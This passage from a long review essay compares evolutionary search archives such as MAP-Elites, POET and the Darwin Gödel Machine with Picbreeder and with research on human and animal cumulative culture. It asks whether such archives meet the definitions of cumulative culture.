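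Restating a problem could matter more than the choice of search method. AlphaEvolve had lowered one mathematical bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and three other methods, ShinkaEvolve and two simple ones, matched it. When the researchers restated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, those three methods reached 0.3482.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) reports better evidence that an archive helps. It compared a full evolutionary system with a simpler version and with repeated prompting from the same starting solution. When packing 32 circles into a square, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26 circles, the simpler version needed more than twice as many trials to match the full system. In further tests, MAP-Elites was one of the components that mattered for beating AlphaEvolve. These experiments used a fairly small language model, and a weaker model may gain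 more from being shown stored programs.

### How much of the archive the winner uses

Pelleriti and colleagues examined the complete records of 121 runs from four systems, with 100 iterations per run. The best program in a run usually had few ancestors, and most programs were dead ends. The median lineage had six steps in mathematical problems and four in programming contests. By comparison, the sounds evolved by Jónsson and colleagues had lineages of about 84 parents on average. A language model needs fewer steps because it can change a lot in each one.

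About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines that an earlier edit had deleted. The most common edits adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score.

These lineages count only parents, but a stored program can also influence the winner by appearing in the prompt as an example. *CodeEvolve* reports that its system beat AlphaEvolve when the model saw other stored programs for inspiration, but not when it saw only the ancestors of the program it was editing. The short lineages may therefore understate what the archive contributed.

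### Problems that models solve directly

Language models have also solved much harder problems in systems that do not resemble MAP-Elites. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, after an internal model had attempted about 4,000 problems. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lehman and Stanley argued for novelty search on the grounds that people often cannot tell which intermediate results will matter. A model with good enough judgement might be able to tell, and would then have less need to store results with no known use yet.

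In one of Wang, Piękos and colleagues' experiments, a coding agent using GPT-5 mini solved 53.2% of the full SWE-bench set before any self-modification. The DGM's best agent had solved 50% after 80 rounds of self-modification, though with an older model and on a smaller selection of tasks. The newer model thus helped about as much as those 80 rounds. Self-modification still raised the GPT-5 mini agent's score to 61.4% after 8,000 tests. A newer model is also not always enough by itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor with the DGM's starting scaffold, but it did better with the evolved one.

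The mathematical results are not evidence for archives without a report that an archive contributed to them. A large swarm of agents produced OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force. Agents in a swarm may share partial results, and a long proof contains many intermediate ones. But proving a result because the next step requires it is different from storing one before anyone knows its use, as an archive does.

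They are not strong evidence against archives in other kinds of search either. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, whereas AlphaEvolve works on problems where a partial success can earn a partial score. The Zarankiewicz project chose evolutionary search because it had worked particularly well for finding complex constructions.

A model that solves a problem directly also starts from earlier human work, because its training data contain theorems, methods and programs that people kept for many different purposes. This leaves less to rediscover during the search. Stronger models probably weaken the case for an archive most when their training data already contain the necessary ideas. Otherwise, the search still has to produce its own intermediate results, and a program that stores them can return to one that looked useless at first.

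## Do people reach inventions by the same indirect routes?

People also build on things that others kept for other reasons, but few inventions have a full record of the steps that led to them. Picbreeder, a website that opened to the public in August 2007, kept such a record for pictures. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) describe in *Picbreeder* how the site worked and what happened in its first three years.

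A visitor saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and got a new set of variants. After some rounds, the visitor could publish a picture. Anyone could then continue from it instead of starting from scratch, which the site called branching. The original stayed available after branching. The published pictures were therefore an archive that supplied parents, like the one in MAP-Elites, except that people decided what to add and what to build on.

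A small neural network produced each picture. For each point, it took the horizontal and vertical position and the distance from the centre, and returned the colour. NEAT, the method used in the novelty search experiments, mutated the networks and gradually enlarged them.

### A face that became a car

By August 2010, the site had received over 85,000 visits and held over 7,500 published pictures. Most visitors only looked at pictures. Just over 500 people had registered, and one of them had published over 2,500 pictures. About 88% of the pictures branched from earlier ones. The average picture had gone through 20 generations in its own breeding session, or 151 counting its ancestors' sessions.

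*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces one car's published ancestors from a face to an eye to a frog. Someone breeding faces had no reason to select for wheels. In 2007, an alien that Stanley was breeding also turned into a race car, according to an article on the website of SPE, the petroleum engineers' society. Other lines were more direct. Secretan and colleagues show eight faces, each more elaborate and easier to recognise than the last.

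Visitors could also rate pictures, which gives some idea of whether highly rated pictures made better parents. The 763 top-rated pictures had an average of 0.37 top-rated children each, compared with 0.09 for all pictures. But about four times as many people branched from them, so much of this advantage may have come from the extra attention. Most top-rated pictures had parents that were not top-rated.

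### Breeding the skull on purpose

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a program could recreate Picbreeder pictures when given them as targets. They chose six pictures and ran the site's own software 20 times for each, with a similarity score replacing the human breeder. They raised the population from 15 to 150 and let each run continue for up to 30,000 generations.

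The score compared the brightness of the two pictures at 128 × 128 points, along with the change in brightness between neighbouring points. For each of these features, the difference was

d = 1 − e^(−5|c − t|)

where c is the candidate's value and t is the target's. The error was the average of d over all features, and

fitness = 1 − error²

A run succeeded if its fitness exceeded 0.75.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs | Connections in the original network | Average connections in successful runs |
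|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

The original skull had taken 74 generations, passing through pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. At 15 pictures per generation, that is about 1,100 pictures, while each failed run went through 4.5 million. This comparison makes Picbreeder look more efficient than it was, because it leaves out all the breeding that did not lead to a skull. Secretan and colleagues put the total at over 140,000 generations for over 7,000 published pictures, not counting sessions that people abandoned. That is roughly two million pictures viewed, still less than half the number in one failed run.

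The target's complexity does not fully explain the failures. A Picbreeder user had found the Warp in five generations, and the Warp's network was smaller than the Eye's, yet no run reproduced it.

### Was the objective wrong, or only the score?

Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate similarity score would have done worse. The pictures leading to the original Eye looked nothing like an eye for about the first seven of its 12 generations, so such a score would have penalised them more. The one run that rediscovered the Eye took 4,840 generations, and its intermediate pictures resembled the Eye from early on.

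They also tested whether the score could guide a search at all by giving the program the correct wiring for the Simple picture, which left only five connection weights to adjust. Of 20 runs, 19 succeeded. This shows that the score works when the target is close, but it is little evidence of whether the score can guide a search to a skull.

The formula barely rewards a search for halving a large error. If the features run from 0 to 1, a completely wrong point has a d of 0.99, and a point half as wrong has a d of 0.92. The score also compares pictures point by point, so a good skull in slightly the wrong place could score badly.

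In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) later trained a network directly on the skull's pixels and got an effectively identical picture, so an explicit target did not prevent them from producing the skull. Instead of trying random mutations, they used gradient descent, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error. They first converted the Picbreeder network into a regular layered form and used that structure for the new network. This helped the training, since gradient descent failed when they used the original wiring.

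Earle and colleagues also report that quality-diversity methods help evolution reach Picbreeder targets where a single objective fails. The 2011 result is therefore best read as a failure of random mutation guided only by resemblance to the target, in a program that kept no varied store of intermediate pictures. Woolley and Stanley were themselves more cautious a year later, writing in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* that the result hints at "missed opportunities" when objective-based search works on its own.

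### The same picture from a different network

Kumar and colleagues were mainly interested in how the two skull networks produced the same picture. Each neuron in these networks has a value at every point in the image, so its activity can be drawn as a picture. In the Picbreeder skull, these inner pictures become symmetric in the early layers and stay that way, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the left and right sides do not match until the final layer.

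They call the copy's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changes to the copy's weights distort the picture in meaningless ways.

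The proposed explanation is the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, so later features could build on that symmetry. The copy was trained directly on the target, and nothing in its training required it to develop symmetry first. If this is right, an indirect route can leave a better foundation for further work even when a direct route reaches the same result.

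Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether a network's internal organisation affects how much it forgets. Using only part of a picture's area, they trained networks towards a variation of the picture and then back towards the original, many times over. The rest of the picture was damaged much less in the Picbreeder networks than in the gradient-trained copies. The variations suited the Picbreeder networks' organisation, which gave those networks an advantage. But new networks also forgot less when they were trained to imitate the orderly internal patterns, so the organisation itself seems to matter.

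It is less clear that the organisation came from searching without a target. Picbreeder also differed from gradient descent in other ways. Its networks started small with few connections, and the people choosing the pictures may have liked symmetry. Kumar and colleagues say they do not know how much NEAT contributed. They suspect the style of search mattered more, because Woolley and Stanley's reruns used NEAT with a target and produced bloated networks. But a network can be larger than necessary without being fractured.

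Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, put more emphasis on the wiring. They kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomised its other weights and trained it by gradient descent. The result was partly orderly, with many symmetric inner pictures. They also repeatedly removed duplicate neurons from a dense network, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343 and again produced clearer patterns. The best number of layers for this varied from picture to picture. None of their networks became as orderly as the Picbreeder original.

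Do and colleagues also consider the Picbreeder evidence limited because people curated the images, and they found similar effects with images from elsewhere. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), including Lehman and Stanley, trained one network to compress another's internal activity, and rewarded the other network for being easy to compress. Gradient descent then produced much more regular networks for Picbreeder images, which suggests that open-ended search may not be necessary for this regularity.

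It is uncertain whether any of this applies to large language models. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had learned addition separately for each. GPT-4 could do both, but they note that its internal organisation might still be fractured.

### Groups that see only some of each other's work

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, ran an experiment that, unlike Picbreeder, had a control group of people working under different conditions. They asked participants to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. The participants were 144 students working in groups of six, according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*

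Each player had 72 trials and tried to earn the highest total score. Players made each remedy by combining three ingredients. The initial set of six ingredients allowed 56 combinations, two of which each unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Remedies based on A1 could lead to A2 and then A3, and those based on B1 could lead to B2 and then B3. To go further, a player needed both A3 and B3.

In the fully connected groups, every player saw the other five players' remedies after each trial. The partly connected groups were split into three pairs, and players saw only their partner's remedies, but from trial 36 on, individuals occasionally visited another pair.

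| Groups that discovered | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

The last row shows a difference between none of the 12 groups in one condition and seven of the 12 in the other. If the connections made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 200 experiments. All seven groups went on to combine the two ingredients.

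The fully connected groups did better at first. When someone found a useful ingredient, others adopted it within two trials in almost 70% of cases. But this soon put the whole group on the same path, and switching to the other would have meant accepting lower scores for a while. On average, these groups found their best remedy after only 35 trials. The pairs progressed more slowly but often took different paths, so a later visit could combine what each path had produced. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs happened to take the same path.

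The task favoured variety because Derex and Boyd designed it so that the best remedies required both paths. They discuss an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts in which well-connected groups did better. Players in that experiment searched a map for the most rewarding position and could jump anywhere at any time, so one lucky move could get a group out of a poor region. Separation seems to help mainly when each discovery opens up the next and separate lines can later combine. *Foundations of the human 2015* reports an earlier experiment in which groups split into three pairs in the same way also showed faster accumulation than fully connected groups of the same size.

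Outside the laboratory, a small, isolated community may lose a difficult skill altogether. This experiment left out that risk, since the players could easily copy an ingredient. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* lists the advantages of larger and denser populations, including more people to learn from and less risk of losing useful inventions. Derex and Boyd therefore expect an intermediate level of contact to work best.

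Computer models partly support this. In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, the group's average payoff was highest at an intermediate number of connections, but the highest level of development kept rising as connections increased. The best number of connections therefore depends on whether one measures the average payoff or the most advanced result. Whiten and colleagues describe suggestive field evidence from the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers whose camps exchange knowledge only intermittently. One study recorded 32 medicinal plants in use among them, and no individual knew them all.

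### Are the cells of an archive like separate groups?

People in a fully connected group abandon a promising but low-scoring line of work because they can all see a higher-scoring one. In MAP-Elites, such a line can survive in its own cell, just as a pair can keep to its own path until it sees a higher-scoring remedy. A goal switch resembles a visit between pairs because it brings one line's results into another.

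The mechanisms differ, though. The pairs stayed on separate paths because they lacked information, while MAP-Elites can draw on its whole archive at any time and keeps its lines apart by rule. Exploring also lowered the players' own scores, but it doesn't lower the score of a stored solution. Most importantly, the successful groups combined two discoveries. Basic MAP-Elites mutates one parent at a time, so it cannot directly combine A3 and B3. AlphaEvolve's islands, which evolve in parallel, are closer to the pairs if programs from different islands can appear in the same prompt.

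Earle and colleagues reran Picbreeder with vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, in place of people. The human archive did better on most measures. In the basic version, the models kept returning to the same few pictures and produced many near-copies. The researchers then gave the models different personalities, such as one "searching for the dry red color of terracotta clay".

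Ten personalities did not increase the visual variety of the archive, which went from 0.614 to 0.605 on Earle and colleagues' measure. Each personality kept to a narrow range of pictures. With 1,000 personalities, variety rose to 0.665, close to the human archive's 0.681. Earle and colleagues suggest that a model in the larger group seldom saw pictures that suited its personality and had to build on ones that suited another. Separate niches may therefore add little variety unless work also moves between them. The extra variety was partly noise, however, since 10–20% of the pictures in the archives with many personalities were patterns that nobody could interpret.

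### Can greatness be planned?

Stanley and Lehman extend their argument from algorithms to human achievement in the 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. In its strongest form, their thesis is that goals work well at short range, where people can see whether the next step will get them there, but that more ambitious goals can mislead people in the way *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* warns that objective functions mislead algorithms. They argue that people who judge their work by how close it seems to such a goal will discard the results they most need, and that measuring more carefully will not help if resemblance to the goal is the wrong thing to measure. People would do better to keep whatever seems interesting and let others build on it, much as evolution produced flight and human intelligence without aiming for either.

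The main objection is that this reasoning starts from successes and works backwards. Every invention has ancestors, and most of them look different from it, whether or not anyone was aiming for it. To judge the advice, we would also need to know how often people followed their interests without inventing anything. Picbreeder's published statistics leave out the sessions that users abandoned. The 2011 reruns have the same problem as the tests of POET, because the targets were pictures that the undirected search had already found.

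Woolley and Stanley reply that the important result was that Picbreeder kept producing interesting pictures, including a dolphin, an octopus and a penguin, not that it produced a skull. This answers the charge of picking one lucky case, but it also changes the claim. The new claim is less useful to someone who needs a skull than to someone who would be happy with any interesting picture.

Some of the evidence does not depend on hindsight. Woolley and Stanley report that newcomers without a target often find an appealing picture within 10 to 30 generations, while users who want a particular picture often find the site frustrating. This comparison is informal, and finding a particular picture is a harder task. Earle and colleagues measured how well the human archive and a set of pictures bred at random covered 1,824 object names from an unrelated dataset. The human archive scored 0.089 and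 the random pictures scored 0.080. People following their interests covered these independently chosen targets better than random breeding did, but there was no directed search for comparison.

Secretan and colleagues found that a picture's total number of generations was closely related to the size of its network but hardly at all to its average rating, where the correlation was 0.088.

Every player in the remedy experiment pursued the same explicit score, and groups still got further when they kept several lines of work apart for a while. An inventor can therefore follow Stanley and Lehman's advice to keep results that have no obvious use yet, and take up other people's, without following their advice to give up a fixed goal.

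## Does an archive meet the definitions of cumulative culture?

An archive and a culture both keep earlier results so that later attempts can start from them. The main definitions of cumulative culture differ on the details, but they all also require social learning, which is the criterion an archive is most likely to fail.

### Four criteria, or fewer

Mesoudi and Thornton compared the definitions that researchers use and drew out four core criteria. A population has to meet all of them:

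1. Behaviour, or something that behaviour produces, changes.
2. Other individuals acquire the change through social learning.
3. The change improves performance.
4. These steps repeat, so that one improvement follows another.

Performance here means whatever the individuals value in the trait, such as the sharpness of a blade or the attractiveness of a style of dress. A trait can perform better without helping anyone have more children. The criteria exclude first names, which come and go without getting better, and improvements that natural selection produces through genes.

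Buskell and Tennie (2021), in *Mere Recurrence and Cumulative Culture at the Margins*, reject the requirement that traits improve. Borg and colleagues, who include both of them, describe the resulting minimal version as the modification and retention of socially transmitted traits. A ritual that grows longer and more demanding with each generation would count, even if it benefited nobody. But the minimal version is still restrictive, because Buskell and Tennie tie cumulative culture to copying know-how, meaning how to do or make something, and to passing on the form of the trait. They also admit that dropping improvement creates a problem they call "mere recurrence". A behaviour can keep reappearing for reasons unrelated to copying, and researchers then have to distinguish this from behaviour that is copied.

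Both definitions come from the study of animals and people. Applying them to search algorithms takes some interpretation, so the verdicts in this table are inferences from how each algorithm works, not published findings.

| | Novelty search | MAP-Elites | POET | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed behaviour | Yes, by mutation | Yes, by mutation | Yes, mainly by training | Yes, a language model edits the code |
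| Social transmission | No, the archive hands on no solutions | Only if copying a stored solution counts | Only if replacing a walker with a copy of another counts | Arguable, since agents read and edit code that earlier agents wrote |
| Improvement | Not required, though skill can rise as a side effect | Yes, within each cell | Yes, on each course | Not required for entry, but better agents have more offspring |
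| Repetition | Change repeats, but improvement need not | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minimal version | No | Form passes on, but no learner copies know-how | Form passes on, but no learner copies know-how | Closest to meeting it |

Novelty search fails the definitions most clearly. Its networks pass from parent to child, but its archive only affects the scores. A behaviour also gets worse, by the program's own measure, as more robots repeat it.

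The other three algorithms meet most of the criteria, but the requirement of improvement fits stepping stones badly because a useful step can look like a loss, as in the finger trap. Under Mesoudi and Thornton's third criterion, such a step would not count as progress when it happened. The minimal definition suits an archive of stepping stones better because the step would count as a retained modification. Under either definition, the answer then depends on whether anything in these systems learns from anything else.

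### Inheritance or learning?

MAP-Elites usually stores instructions for building a solution, such as the wiring of a neural network. Copying and mutating these instructions closely resembles the genetic adaptation that Mesoudi and Thornton exclude from cumulative culture. The child solution never observes its parent, and nothing has to understand the instructions before they can be reused.

POET's walkers do learn, but only from their own practice. In a transfer, the resident walker learns nothing from the newcomer, because the program replaces the resident with a copy of the newcomer.

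Whether a result counts as cumulative culture can depend on the definition of social learning, as an experiment with baboons shows. Each baboon had to remember a pattern of stimuli produced by the previous baboon's choices, and performance improved along the chain. Whiten and colleagues list the result as a case of cumulative cultural evolution. Mesoudi and Thornton object that the baboons had no direct opportunity to learn from one another, since the experiment carried the patterns between them. The same objection applies to MAP-Elites, because an archive's program also carries results from one candidate to the next.

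Another objection, that a program copies its archive exactly while people make mistakes and reinterpret what they copy, is weaker because none of the criteria requires mistakes. Borg and colleagues point out that the first replicating molecules copied less accurately than DNA does, so accurate copying itself evolved. Exact copying matters more because it avoids relearning. Copying a walker takes the same effort whether the walker has trained for ten iterations or three thousand, while people have to learn arithmetic before calculus. Mesoudi and Thornton describe models in which accumulation slows down because each generation has more to learn.

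In culture, copying is often a source of variation. Violin makers, for example, could have produced new designs simply by copying old ones imperfectly. Copying in an evolutionary algorithm is exact, so the designer has to supply the variation and chooses how much.

Central selection is also a weak reason to deny that an archive is cumulative culture. A program decides what the archive keeps, whereas people in an informal craft tradition choose for themselves whom to copy. But schools and patent offices also apply common rules to what people learn or submit, and mathematics and engineering still count as culture.

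On the other side, Borg and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that anything that reproduces with variation and selection evolves, whether in cells, minds or computers. This makes it reasonable to say that an archive evolves, but genes evolve too, so evolving is not enough to make the process cultural.

Their list of differences between culture and genes is more useful here. A cultural trait can have any number of "parents", pass between members of the same generation, and change within a lifetime. POET has the last two features. Its transfers take place between walkers that exist at the same time, and each copy includes everything the walker has learned in training, whereas genes do not pass on what a parent has learned. Basic MAP-Elites has none of the three, since each child has one parent and a stored solution never changes.

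The case for calling this culture is stronger when the algorithm uses a language model. Social learning includes learning from what others have made, and a model that reads a stored program and writes a better one does something similar. It can keep the parts that seem useful, discard the rest and combine several programs included in the same prompt. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a less clear case than other systems of this type because each agent edits a copy of its own code, which is closer to a parent designing its child than to a learner studying someone else's work.

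The learning is also brief. The model's weights stay the same, so it retains nothing after writing the new program, and only the archive carries information over to the next call. People rely on books in a similar way, but reading a book usually changes the reader.

If "social learning" were defined loosely enough to include MAP-Elites, it would also include ordinary breeding, which would defeat the purpose of the criterion. It seems more sensible to require a learner that takes in another's behaviour or product and works out what to do with it. That would exclude novelty search, MAP-Elites and probably POET, but include at least some archives that language models read.

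### Criteria that animals have not met

Mesoudi and Thornton add five extended criteria, which they have so far found only in human culture. Archives do surprisingly well on some of them.

Cumulative culture can diversify, as when hunters developed both the bow and the spear-thrower. MAP-Elites does this by design. Cumulative culture can also involve exaptation, the use of something for a purpose other than its original one. Mesoudi and Thornton's example is Viagra, which its inventors intended for angina. Goal switching resembles exaptation. Culture can also create new standards of success, as when cars gave manufacturers a reason to improve rubber tyres. In POET, the walkers' skill determines which new courses are neither too easy nor too hard, although the program, not the walkers, makes the courses.

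Recombination is less common in these algorithms, and basic MAP-Elites cannot combine two elites. Mesoudi and Thornton cite a study of patents which found that inventions combining two or more earlier patents had made up a growing share of the total since 1870. The remaining criterion is functional dependence, in which a later trait needs an earlier one. This is harder to judge from an archive's records.

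Archives therefore meet some criteria that no animal has met, but they fail or barely meet one that many animals meet easily. The core criteria may not require much intelligence. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reports that simulated travellers improved their routes cumulatively without sophisticated communication or thought, much as the homing pigeons did.

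### Could one learner have got there alone?

Some researchers doubt that apes copy techniques from one another at all. In *The zone of latent solutions and its relevance to understanding ape cultures*, Tennie, Bandini and colleagues (2020) argue that ape traditions consist largely or entirely of behaviour that each ape can work out for itself. They call the range of such behaviour the zone of latent solutions. On this view, seeing others crack nuts only makes a young chimpanzee more likely to try. This can make nut-cracking common in one group and rare in another, even though each youngster reinvents the technique.

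They illustrate the difference with the telephone game, in which players whisper a sentence along a line and it usually changes on the way. In their variant, each player passes on only a tap on the shoulder, and a separate whisperer behind each player supplies the sentence. All the players end up with nearly the same sentence, although none of them copied it from another. An observer who judged by similarity alone would probably guess that these players were copying and those in the ordinary game were not.

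Nut-cracking seems to fit the variant. Excavated tools suggest that chimpanzees used the same basic technique 4,300 years ago. If they had copied it from one another, Tennie and colleagues would expect copying errors to have changed it at least a little. They concede that this stability is not conclusive, because people still use one kind of bone tool much as Neanderthals did. In experiments, captive primates that had probably never seen nut-cracking have also developed it. *Spontaneous reoccurrence of “scooping”, a wild tool-use behaviour, in naïve chimpanzees* reports the same result for another wild technique.

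There is evidence on the other side too. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* states its finding in its title. Whiten and colleagues also describe excavations showing that the stones capuchin monkeys used to crack nuts changed in four phases over 3,000 years, though a change in tools doesn't by itself show that the monkeys copied one another.

Humans also have a zone of latent solutions, but Tennie and colleagues argue that people get beyond it by copying. Nobody on an island without access to Shakespeare's plays would write them again. The same claim is hard to test for ordinary technology. Mesoudi and Thornton point out that people in any experiment have already learned a lot from others, and that experiments last a few hours rather than a lifetime. *Complexity and technological evolution* notes that the usual evidence is stories about lost European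 explorers who died where local people lived comfortably. People have never needed to invent most technologies from scratch, so nobody knows whether one person could.

Mesoudi and Thornton suggest measuring how learnable a trait is by the chance that a naive individual discovers it alone, or by how long this takes. A neural network trained from scratch can serve as the naive individual. Researchers trained new walkers directly on hard courses that POET had solved. Each walker had the right body, the same reward and plenty of practice, but no access to anything other walkers had learned, and all of them failed. By this measure, the skills of POET's walkers were well outside the reach of a lone learner.

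The comparison with an ape experiment is only partial, because an untrained network knows far less than any ape, which comes to the test with an evolved brain and years of experience. *Clarifying Misconceptions of the Zone of Latent Solutions Hypothesis*, which defends the hypothesis, rejects the idea that the test needs fully naive individuals. A fairer test would use a lone walker that could already cross easy ground. POET's curriculum control came closer to this, and its walkers managed the easier targets but not the hardest.

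A network's zone also depends on how researchers train it. They cannot replace an ape's way of learning, but they can train the same network with a different method or give it ten times as many attempts. The failures therefore show what one method could not reach in a given number of attempts.

It is also unclear what counts as an individual in POET. A network may be passed down through a long series of courses, improving on each. If the whole series counts as one life, much of what looks like tradition is a single learner's training. The runs without transfers are a better test of what the walkers gained from one another, because each line could still practise on a series of courses but could not receive a walker from another line. Those runs never solved the hardest grade of course. However, they did not remove inheritance, since each new course began with a copy of its parent course's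 walker.

For language models, the equivalent test is repeated sampling, which did at least as well as a system with an archive on some mathematical problems. The solutions to those problems may lie within the model's zone, which is wide because the model has learned from so much human writing. Recurrence alone is ambiguous here too, because a model that restores a deleted line during an evolutionary coding run may have copied it from a stored program or simply written it again.

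### Tall and wide accumulation

A collection can grow without anything in it becoming more advanced, so Borg and colleagues distinguish two patterns. Tall accumulation builds on one tradition, with each step depending on the last. For example, someone who kills fish with a stick sharpens it, others make it longer to stand farther from the fish, and later people add a stone tip and invent a device for throwing it. Wide accumulation adds new traditions that are independent of one another. Chimpanzees use grass to fish for termites, sticks to reach distant objects and branches to scoop up algae, and they could have started with any of these.

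One way to apply the distinction is to ask whether the steps could have happened in a different order. By this test, novelty search is mainly wide, because it collects different behaviours. MAP-Elites is also wide, because it tries to fill every cell, but it grows taller too when an elite's descendants keep improving. A long lineage isn't necessarily tall, however. For example, some of the many changes behind each evolved sound might have worked just as well in another order.

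POET is the best example of both branching and dependence on earlier skills. Its list of obstacle courses spreads out in several directions, and the faster gait on flat ground clearly depended on learning to stand.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements build on one another less than they appear to. For example, retrying after an empty solution does not depend on summarising old messages, so an agent that does both has accumulated separate improvements. The file-editing tool is a better example of later improvements building on earlier ones, because successive agents improved it.

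Goal switching fits neither pattern well. Borg and colleagues point out that changing traditions becomes harder as each one develops, since skill at making nets does not help much with spear-throwers. A village that gave up nets to try spears would risk going hungry, whereas MAP-Elites uses only one trial to switch goals.

They also suggest that human ancestors gathered a wide range of traditions before building very far on any of them, and ask whether open-ended systems generally develop in that order. POET did not need a wide range to start with. It began with one flat course, then widened its range and built on earlier results at the same time.

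### How archives and cultures lose things

People can lose a skill gradually without anyone deciding to give it up. In an influential model of this process by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, which Mesoudi and Thornton describe, each member of a new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the previous one. Most fall short, and a few do better through luck or a fortunate mistake.

Suppose each learner has a 1 in 50 chance of matching or beating the expert. Among 200 learners, there is a 98% chance that at least one will. Among ten learners, the chance is only 18%. In most generations of the smaller group, the best learner is therefore worse than the old expert, and the next generation has a poorer model to copy. This is one explanation for how a small or isolated population, such as Tasmania's, can lose complex tools.

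An archive does not degrade gradually in this way. A stored solution is unchanged after a million trials, even if nothing has used it since it was added. An archive loses a solution all at once, when a rule removes it, as when MAP-Elites replaces an elite or a course expires in POET. Generating more candidates would not prevent these losses, though more cells in MAP-Elites or a longer list in POET might.

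A replaced elite resembles a technique that people abandon for a better one, but old techniques often survive for a while in a few people's memories or in objects that somebody can study. When MAP-Elites deletes an elite, its traits survive only if a descendant in another cell still has them. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this loss by keeping every working agent, but a weak agent with many offspring has little chance of becoming a parent again.

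POET's expired courses have a closer parallel among animals. Whiten and colleagues describe bighorn sheep that people moved to unfamiliar parts of the United States. The sheep normally followed fresh spring growth uphill, but they didn't do this in their new home. The behaviour came back over decades, and each generation seems to have added to what it learned from the last. The sheep could no longer use their knowledge once they left the landscape it applied to, whereas POET removes a course and the walker adapted to it together.

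Archives also have an unusually strict ratchet. As long as the scores are reliable, the best result in a MAP-Elites cell cannot get worse. In the original POET, results could get worse because a new agent sometimes replaced a better one after a lucky score. People make a similar mistake when they copy someone who succeeded by luck.

### Agents that read what others leave behind

*TerraLingua* (2026) tested an artificial society that looks more like a culture than any of the four algorithms. Its agents run on a language model and live on a 50-by-50 grid. Each run began with 20 agents and lasted up to 3,000 steps. An agent dies after 100 steps, or sooner if it runs out of energy, which it gets from food. It can move, send messages, give or steal energy, and spend energy to produce offspring with a slightly altered personality.

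Agents can also write short texts, which the paper calls artefacts, and leave them on the grid. Other agents that find a text can read, edit, carry or destroy it. The model's weights never change and each agent has only a short memory, so information outlasts its author mainly through these texts. The simulator sets the rules for survival and personality change, but no central program ranks the texts, and the agents decide which ones to write and revise.

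Another language model later scored each text's novelty from 0 to 5 against everything written earlier in the run, averaging five attempts, and judged which earlier texts had influenced each one. In the main version of the experiment, most texts scored zero. Only 0.4% scored above 3, including 0.21% that scored above 4.2. *TerraLingua* attributes the zeros to extensive reuse and minor variation.

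A text could score high without being very original. "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 because it came at the very start, while a later offer to trade scored 1. Runs of different lengths are therefore hard to compare. With plentiful food, 1.06% of texts reached the highest range, but those populations lasted only 419 steps on average, compared with 1,671 in the main version, so new texts had fewer old ones to repeat.

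Many texts built on earlier ones. In the main version, the longest chain of influence averaged 175 texts per run. In one family of texts, notes about first meetings led to proposals for working together, then to rules for sharing energy and finally to a master plan that also used other agents' maps of food. Not all changes were improvements. Late in one run, a text ordered everyone to report to a particular square, and about a hundred steps later another called for freedom from such orders. A sequence like this fits the minimal definition more easily than a definition that requires better performance.

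In a control version, agents could write texts but not see any afterwards. Chains of influence stayed short, even though these populations lasted longer. The texts were also simpler, averaging 0.60 on a combined measure of vocabulary, grammar and predictability, compared with 0.68 in the main version. This is good evidence that seeing texts helped the agents build on one another's work, although a language model judged the influence.

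TerraLingua provides much weaker evidence of improvement. The populations that could not read the texts survived for 2,251 steps on average, about a third longer than those that could. The paper suggests that this was because they had less to think about. Agents with readable texts wrote more of them, 5.3 each compared with 3.3, but writing more is an improvement only if the texts are useful. Sharing them did not help the populations survive longer, which is the most important measure for agents that can starve. TerraLingua therefore meets the minimal definition more convincingly than it meets Mesoudi and Thornton's.

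The zone of latent solutions is also still a difficulty. Agents wrote a "collaboration wiki" and several manifestos, but the model had already learned about both in training, so a single agent might have written either without reading anything on the grid. The control does not rule this out, because its agents could still exchange messages. An agent without access to messages or texts would be closer to an isolated person, but it would still have what the model learned from human writing.

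## Can the accumulation go on without limit?

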